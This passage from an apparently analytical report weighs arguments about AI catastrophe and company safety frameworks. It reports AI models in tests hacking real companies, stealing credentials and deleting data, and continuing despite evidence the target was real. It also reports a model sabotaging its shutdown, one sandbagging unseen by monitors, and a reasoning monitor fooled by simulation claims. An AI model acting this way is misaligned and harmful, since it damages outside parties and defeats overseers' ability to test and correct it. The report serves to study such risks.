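One of Nordmann's targets is Nick Bostrom, who had written that assuming human-level AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that we should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann calls the prospect "incredible" and accuses Bostrom of treating two outcomes as equally likely because neither is certain. Nordmann is right that uncertainty doesn't make outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing a coin's bias doesn't make the coin fair. But Bostrom's conclusion requires only that the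 chance isn't negligible, and it has held up much better than Nordmann's judgement. A rule that we should worry only about credible futures is only as reliable as our judgement of which futures are credible.

### Hansson's two tests

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) calls reasoning of the form "A can lead to B, B would be bad, so we shouldn't do A" a "mere possibility argument". He doesn't think such arguments always fail. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone says it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but the visitor should still put it down.

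Most decisions are harder because each option has possible consequences. Someone might want to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ, because the devices could turn out to be toxic after years of use. But the devices could also cure people whom existing drugs can't. Such arguments can also be made against almost any action, since it could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

Hansson therefore proposes two tests. One is to look for an opposite outcome that is at least as plausible and at least as important. An army could use insect-sized flying robots to attack, but it could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. The other is to ask whether the harm is just as possible without the technology. The fear that nanotechnology would divide rich from poor fails this test, because any useful new technology might do the same.

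The same fear about AI fails for the same reason. But the fear that an AI might work against its operators passes that test, because a vaccine or a bridge can't do that. It does less well on the test of opposite outcomes, because an AI that might exterminate us might also save us from extinction by stopping a pandemic. If we know only that both are possible, neither possibility settles what to do. We would also need an argument that one is more likely, and that takes evidence about AI.

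Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* calls such symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary" because more detailed considerations will make them obsolete. That seems right, but they are still useful for rejecting bad arguments early.

### Possible, impossible and neither

Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that we need to distinguish scenarios that researchers have shown to be consistent with what we know, scenarios they have shown to be inconsistent with it, and scenarios for which they have shown neither. All three kinds occur in the AI debate. A model that sabotages its own shutdown is possible, because Palisade has observed one doing so. A program that correctly decides whether any given program will harm people is impossible. Nobody has yet shown whether an AI could permanently take control from humanity.

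*Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) describes the mistakes people make with possibilities that have been neither proven nor ruled out. One is to treat them as impossible. In 2001, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took its range for future sea-level rise entirely from models that left out an important mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. A rise above that range was unproven, but nobody had ruled it out.

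Another mistake is to conclude that something can't happen because every known account of how it might happen has failed. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, physicists argued that no consistent theory allowed it to make black holes that would swallow the Earth. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but points out that there might be a theory nobody has thought of. The physicists' better argument was that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions throughout the history of the Earth and the stars without destroying them, but there is no comparable natural evidence about AI.

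Betz also distinguishes what is possible from what someone can bring about. The number of Sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even, but nobody can make it even. Likewise, an AI takeover scenario may be consistent with everything we know and still require luck that no AI could arrange.

Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, objects that Betz asks too much by requiring possible scenarios to be consistent with everything we know. Climate scientists discuss whether collapsing ice cliffs could help Antarctica add more than a metre to sea level by 2100, without checking this against all of human knowledge. Katzav counts a scenario as possible if we don't know it to be false and it fits at least an approximate understanding of how the relevant system works. This standard is easier to apply to AI, but it still requires a mechanism, and researchers disagree about how training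 shapes an AI's goals.

The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) bases a six-level scale partly on Betz's work. She classes a scenario as "borderline impossible" if experts seriously disagree about whether it could happen. That label favours the sceptics, because "borderline possible" would describe the same disagreement equally well.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Economists and insurers usually compare risks by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This works well for risks like house fires, but badly when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast.

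Suppose a government can fund either a hospital programme that will certainly save 1,000 lives or a project that slightly reduces the chance of human extinction. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. It would also prevent perhaps 10¹⁶ future lives, if the Earth could otherwise have supported a billion people at a time, each living a century, for a billion years.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting future people |
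|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 |

If we count future people, the project saves more expected lives than the hospital even at a probability of one in a trillion. At one in a quadrillion, it saves only ten, fewer than the hospital. The decision therefore depends on the probability, but nobody can tell a trillionth from a quadrillionth for an event that has never happened, or even be sure that the project reduces the risk instead of raising it.

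Yudkowsky named the extreme version Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks for your money and threatens to use magic powers to kill a huge number of people if you refuse. If you find this too unlikely to act on, the stranger names a larger number. If you maximize expected value, you should pay as soon as the number grows faster than your doubt. One answer is Hansson's search for opposite outcomes, since the stranger might equally kill those people because you paid. Another is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then a company could split one serious risk into a million tiny ones and ignore them all.

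In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare worries about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is. They are right that an infinite loss would end all debate. But extinction is a finite loss, and many people who fear it put the probability at a few per cent or more. A 5% chance of killing everyone alive means 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The real disagreement is about whether 5% is close to the right probability.

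### Steps and routes

People usually estimate the probability of an AI takeover by breaking the scenario into steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance of an AI capable of taking over, a 20% chance that such an AI would want to, a 50% chance that it would then get past its overseers, and a 20% chance that its plan would work. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1%.

If the AI has five independent plans, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%, which raises the total to 3.4%. Adding more plans can't raise the total above 5%, because every plan depends on the first three steps. Doubling the chance that the AI wants control would double the total. So it can be more useful to argue about an AI's goals than about whether it would use a virus or a molecular assembler.

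Multiplying probabilities across steps and combining them across routes are both easy to abuse. A sceptic can divide any story into 20 steps, give each an 80% chance, and get about 1%. An alarmed person can list 20 routes to disaster and treat them as independent when they all need the same unlikely step.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways. AI may never become powerful enough to destroy us because the science is too hard (a technical plateau), or because people ban it (a cultural plateau). Failing that, powerful AI may have goals that don't lead it to destroy us (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the four chances of failure, each estimated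 on the assumption that the earlier defences have failed:

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

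Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must think alignment or oversight is at least 75% likely to succeed to keep the risk from exceeding 5%.

The table shows clearly where people disagree, but it can't establish who is right. The percentages are illustrations, and the total depends on how many defences we count. A fifth defence with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. The result covers a few thousand years, and "destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives. Someone could accept 5% on those terms and still think extinction this century very unlikely.

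The long period matters most for oversight, where Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks build up. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over 1,000 years, but if the annual risk starts there and halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 2%. They reply that new capabilities will keep causing periods of danger before safety methods catch up. That forecast about technology may be true, but the arithmetic of cumulative risk can't support it.

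The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in reply that the first defence is less complete than it looks. Drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she separates sudden catastrophes from damage that accumulates. Before a financial crisis, banks gradually become more fragile until a shock brings many of them down, and no single bank has to be powerful enough to cause the crisis. AI systems that are too weak to overthrow anyone could make governments, armies and markets fragile in the same way. If there is a 2% chance of such a disaster even after a technical plateau, the strong optimist's risk rises from 0.01% to about 1.8%.

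### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle is a way to decide without precise probabilities. As Vredenburgh roughly states it, decision-makers should not choose policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. The case for the principle is strongest when the harm is irreversible and the evidence may come too late. Asbestos causes cancers that usually appear decades after people inhale it, so by the time doctors had good evidence, many workers could no longer be saved. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to learn from the evidence.

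The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning advanced AI might deprive people of a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, or leave the technology to governments that develop it in secret. A ban can be lifted later, but that would not bring back people who died of disease in the meantime.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases where we lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain from taking the risk, and face an unacceptable worst outcome that is also realistic. This avoids the paralysis, but it doesn't settle the question for AI, because people hope to gain a lot from AI and disagree about whether the worst outcome is realistic.

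Vredenburgh adds that the verdict depends on how many decisions we consider together. Suppose each new AI model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that judges models one at a time might approve every one, since each risk is small and each benefit large. After 1,000 models, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%, which the same government might never have accepted. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge models individually or together. A government could set a limit for the total risk and divide it among models, as some countries do with carbon emissions, but it would need a way to measure each model's share. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the total risk, given their record on climate change.

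### Who has to prove what

Curry describes two ways to assign the burden of proof. It falls on the people who say a scenario is possible if we want to confirm that possibility, and on the people who deny it if we want to refute it. Each side then has to defend its own claim, and a scenario may remain undecided.

Many writers on AI try to win by deciding which side has the burden of proof, which lets the other side win whenever the evidence is poor. Cappelen and colleagues say openly that their approach puts the burden on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. Nordmann would put it on those who ask for attention to a future technology, and compares the opposite approach to creationists demanding that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt.

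Richards and colleagues accept that extinction by a rogue superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility" but call it extremely unlikely. Their best reason, which AI Impacts also gives, is that AI still depends on people. They add that each step towards a fully automated supply chain would give people a chance to intervene, though this helps only if someone is willing to do so.

Richards and colleagues are less careful with their own predictions. They reject the argument that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, because evolution doesn't work that way. But they then use evolution to argue that AI and humans will probably come to depend on each other. If evolution is a poor guide to how an AI would treat us, it is a poor guide to both extinction and mutual dependence.

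They also note that governments spend little on preventing asteroid strikes because a large one is improbable. But astronomers can support that judgement with evidence from craters and with surveys that have found most of the large asteroids near the Earth. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so an estimate of "extremely unlikely" there needs as much support as one of "at least 5%".

Both sides have set the bar low for themselves, Yudkowsky with diamondoid bacteria and some sceptics with the no-free-lunch theorems.

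The burden of proof should also depend on what someone wants done. The visitor with the pistol loses nothing by putting it down, so a bare possibility is reason enough. A researcher who wants money to study whether models resist shutdown needs somewhat more, and a government that wants to close an industry used by a billion people needs much more.

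## Evidence that turns a possibility into a credible threat

A bare possibility may justify putting down a pistol, but costly action needs evidence. Seven tests help to show how far a warning has got:

1. No law of nature forbids the harm.
2. Someone has described a route to it, step by step.
3. Someone has estimated the time, the cost and the scarcest inputs.
4. Researchers have shown the main steps separately.
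5. Some person, group or AI system could carry out the steps, and would.
6. Existing defences would not stop them.
7. The people giving the warning have said what finding would make them less worried.

Suppose a guard warns that thieves could tunnel into a bank vault. The guard describes a route from the cellar next door, through 12 metres of clay, and calculates that four people with hired equipment could dig it in three weekends. Thieves have dug such tunnels elsewhere, a gang of bank robbers has just rented the cellar, and the vault's alarm covers only the door. The guard adds that a survey showing solid rock would remove the concern. The bank should act on this warning, though it could ignore a guard who said only that a tunnel is physically possible.

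No single source contains this whole sequence of tests, but several of the tests have clear precedents. The test of natural law is the ordinary standard of physical possibility. The demand for a route comes from the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a risk as plausible only if the company can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its danger levels on foreseeable paths to such harm. The question of who could do it comes from Betz's distinction between what is possible and what someone can bring about. The question of who would do it comes from Google's framework, under which the company considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models and a model's tendency to misbehave. The test of defences also has a precedent there,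 since Google assesses the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

This report proposes judging a possible threat by its cost, by whether its main steps have been demonstrated separately, and by whether its proponents have stated a finding that would count against it. Marinko's doubts about self-copying spacecraft show why cost matters. The case for molecular assemblers is stalled because nobody has demonstrated the main steps. The third test borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule something out.

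A warning that passes only some of the tests can still justify a cheap precaution.

### What the companies require

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning people couldn't already cause the same harm at the same scale or cost without advanced AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

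Each area has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger. A model above the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one above the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI puts less developed concerns, such as an AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, into separate "research categories" and funds further study of them.

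Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed tests. Once models can do certain dangerous things, the company recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. One of its thresholds is an AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

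Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but under the new policy, evidence of danger no longer leads automatically to a pause. GovAI also notes that company frameworks have helped form the basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

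The companies' tests overlap heavily with the seven above. They cover routes, actors and defences. A threshold also serves as a stated finding, because a model that stays below it counts as acceptably safe. But each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether they pass.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence for governments without setting thresholds or recommending policies. It reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models that year without proof that the models were dangerous, because testing couldn't rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons.

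### What AI adds

Libraries and search engines also contain dangerous information, so the companies ask about marginal risk, which is how much an AI adds to what people can already do. This turns Hansson's question, whether the harm is just as possible without the technology, into something researchers can measure. The answer depends on the baseline:

| Company | A threshold for dangerous biological help | Baseline |
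|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Someone with basic training can create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Groups with low to medium resources can cause additional severe harm | No generative AI |
| Anthropic | A well-funded team no longer needs one of a few hundred top specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |

A fixed baseline matters because comparing each new model with its rivals can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1% without AI, and the first capable model raises it to 2%. Five other companies then release similar models. Each adds almost nothing, because attackers could already use the first, so all five can truthfully report a tiny marginal risk. The first company can soon report the same, since withdrawing its model would no longer help. None of the six companies' assessments would then show that the risk has doubled.

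Google and OpenAI both allow comparisons with rivals when deciding which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's written conditions are strict. It may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if it remains more protective than the rival.

Researchers can measure marginal risk by comparing people given an AI with people given only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this with novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

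This is strong evidence that AI helps with the desk work. Making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, which people learn largely by practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Four of the 77 novices who could use AI completed the full series of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

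So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference could have been chance. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their success. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result is poor evidence about late-2026 models.

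Together, the two studies suggest that laboratory work was still the bottleneck for novices in 2025. Someone who read only the first might have concluded that AI had made novices four times as dangerous.

### Computer intrusion

For years, the idea that an AI might break into computers nobody had meant it to attack was a thought experiment. No law of physics ruled it out, and human hackers had demonstrated every step, but nobody knew whether an AI could combine the steps or whether it would.

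Evidence that people would use AI this way came first. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over the following months, including hacking, scams and biological misuse.

Then AI companies found that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed a similar case. Google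 later confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems.

Anthropic's cases are the best documented. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four, including one that the company found after its first announcement. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but the test environment was accidentally left connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

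Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

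Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the target was real didn't change the model's behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to judge the target real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly.

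These incidents show that an AI can break into a real organisation that no person chose as a target, and that a model may carry on despite good evidence that it is causing harm. They are much weaker evidence for an AI takeover. The models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

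The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four cases, but most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after writing that the environment was simulated, so their real-world rate could be lower.

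The evidence on defences is mixed. The attacked organisations failed to keep the models out. But the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, and the company calculates that its filters for released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor that examines a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Faulty isolation doesn't explain all the unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

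In the same weeks, OpenAI had to apply its thresholds to their hardest case. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did far better than the previous model. In trials led by human experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks.

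Two days later OpenAI released the model with new safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The threshold served its purpose by leading to real changes before anyone was hurt. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI itself judged whether the model it wanted to sell was safe enough.

### Mirror bacteria

There has been no such incident with mirror bacteria, because nobody has made one. Many molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed components, and DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, the handedness of all these molecules would be reversed.

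In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror cell could be extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala had been working towards making one, and stopped. The group published a 299-page technical report with the warning so readers could check the argument step by step.

Their main reason was that living things defend themselves by recognising the shapes of molecules. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have reversed shapes, so much of the immune system might fail to respond to it. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably also struggle to attack it. If it could grow outside a laboratory, it might infect people, animals and plants, and nobody would have a way to remove it from the environment.

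The case that mirror bacteria are physically possible is unusually good. Chemistry works almost identically in a mirror, so every ordinary bacterium is close to proof that a mirror version could exist. Drexler had no comparable evidence for machines that build diamond. Chemists have also made mirror versions of some biological molecules. But no one has yet built even an ordinary living cell entirely from non-living parts, and the group expected a mirror cell to require at least a decade, large investments and major technical advances.

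Some critics objected that a mirror bacterium might starve, since it couldn't digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat. The group replied that it could live on some common nutrients that have no handedness. This seems right about survival, but it is much less certain how fast such an organism would grow or spread in the wild. Other scientists thought the danger too distant to justify restrictions now. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that people should distinguish research on these molecules from attempts to create a mirror organism. Mirror molecules might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues had not proposed to stop research on mirror molecules.

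The case for treating mirror bacteria as a threat is weakest on who would build one. Nobody can at present, and many of the scientists best placed to try have said they won't. A terrorist group would need skills that the world's best laboratories lack. For now the threat comes mainly from well-meaning research that gradually makes the last steps easy.

The warning is still credible enough to justify the group's request that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work. Complying requires little sacrifice, because few people were trying. The group also said it would change its position given compelling evidence that mirror life would not be so dangerous. Researchers can look for some of that evidence without making anything alive, for example by studying how immune cells respond to harmless mirror molecules. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee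 recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, though its recommendations are not binding.

The estimate of a decade could become outdated if AI speeds up biology, so a government that relies on it should check it against progress on the hardest steps every year or two.

### Where the tests fail

Some threats develop with little warning. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day or so, Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, but he knew of no element that would sustain one. Someone applying the seven tests in 1937 would have found a vague route and no demonstration of its main step. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and less than seven years later atomic bombs destroyed two cities.

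Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. A United Nations scientific panel similarly warned in July 2026 that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other, so the two opinions are not independent, but the history of nuclear weapons supports them.

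In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's criteria cover only specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The same objection applies to any test that asks for a route, since an AI more capable than its developers might find one they hadn't imagined. The criticism is fair, but without the requirement, anyone could justify any warning by appealing to an unknown route.

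Researchers can get around part of the problem by testing what many routes to harm have in common. Whatever route a hostile AI took, it would have to be willing to cause harm, get past its overseers and keep people from stopping it. Experiments can measure this willingness and these abilities without anyone guessing the route. But the experiments also have gaps. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, which is the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 did its damage.

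Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. A failed attempt to demonstrate a danger is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such a model than for a chemical or a machine.

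OpenAI's decision in August is a partial remedy, because the company acted once it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting to confirm it. That lower standard of evidence is reasonable when the precaution is a few weeks' delay and tighter security. It would be much harder to defend as grounds for a permanent ban, since almost nobody can rule out every danger from a system they don't fully understand.
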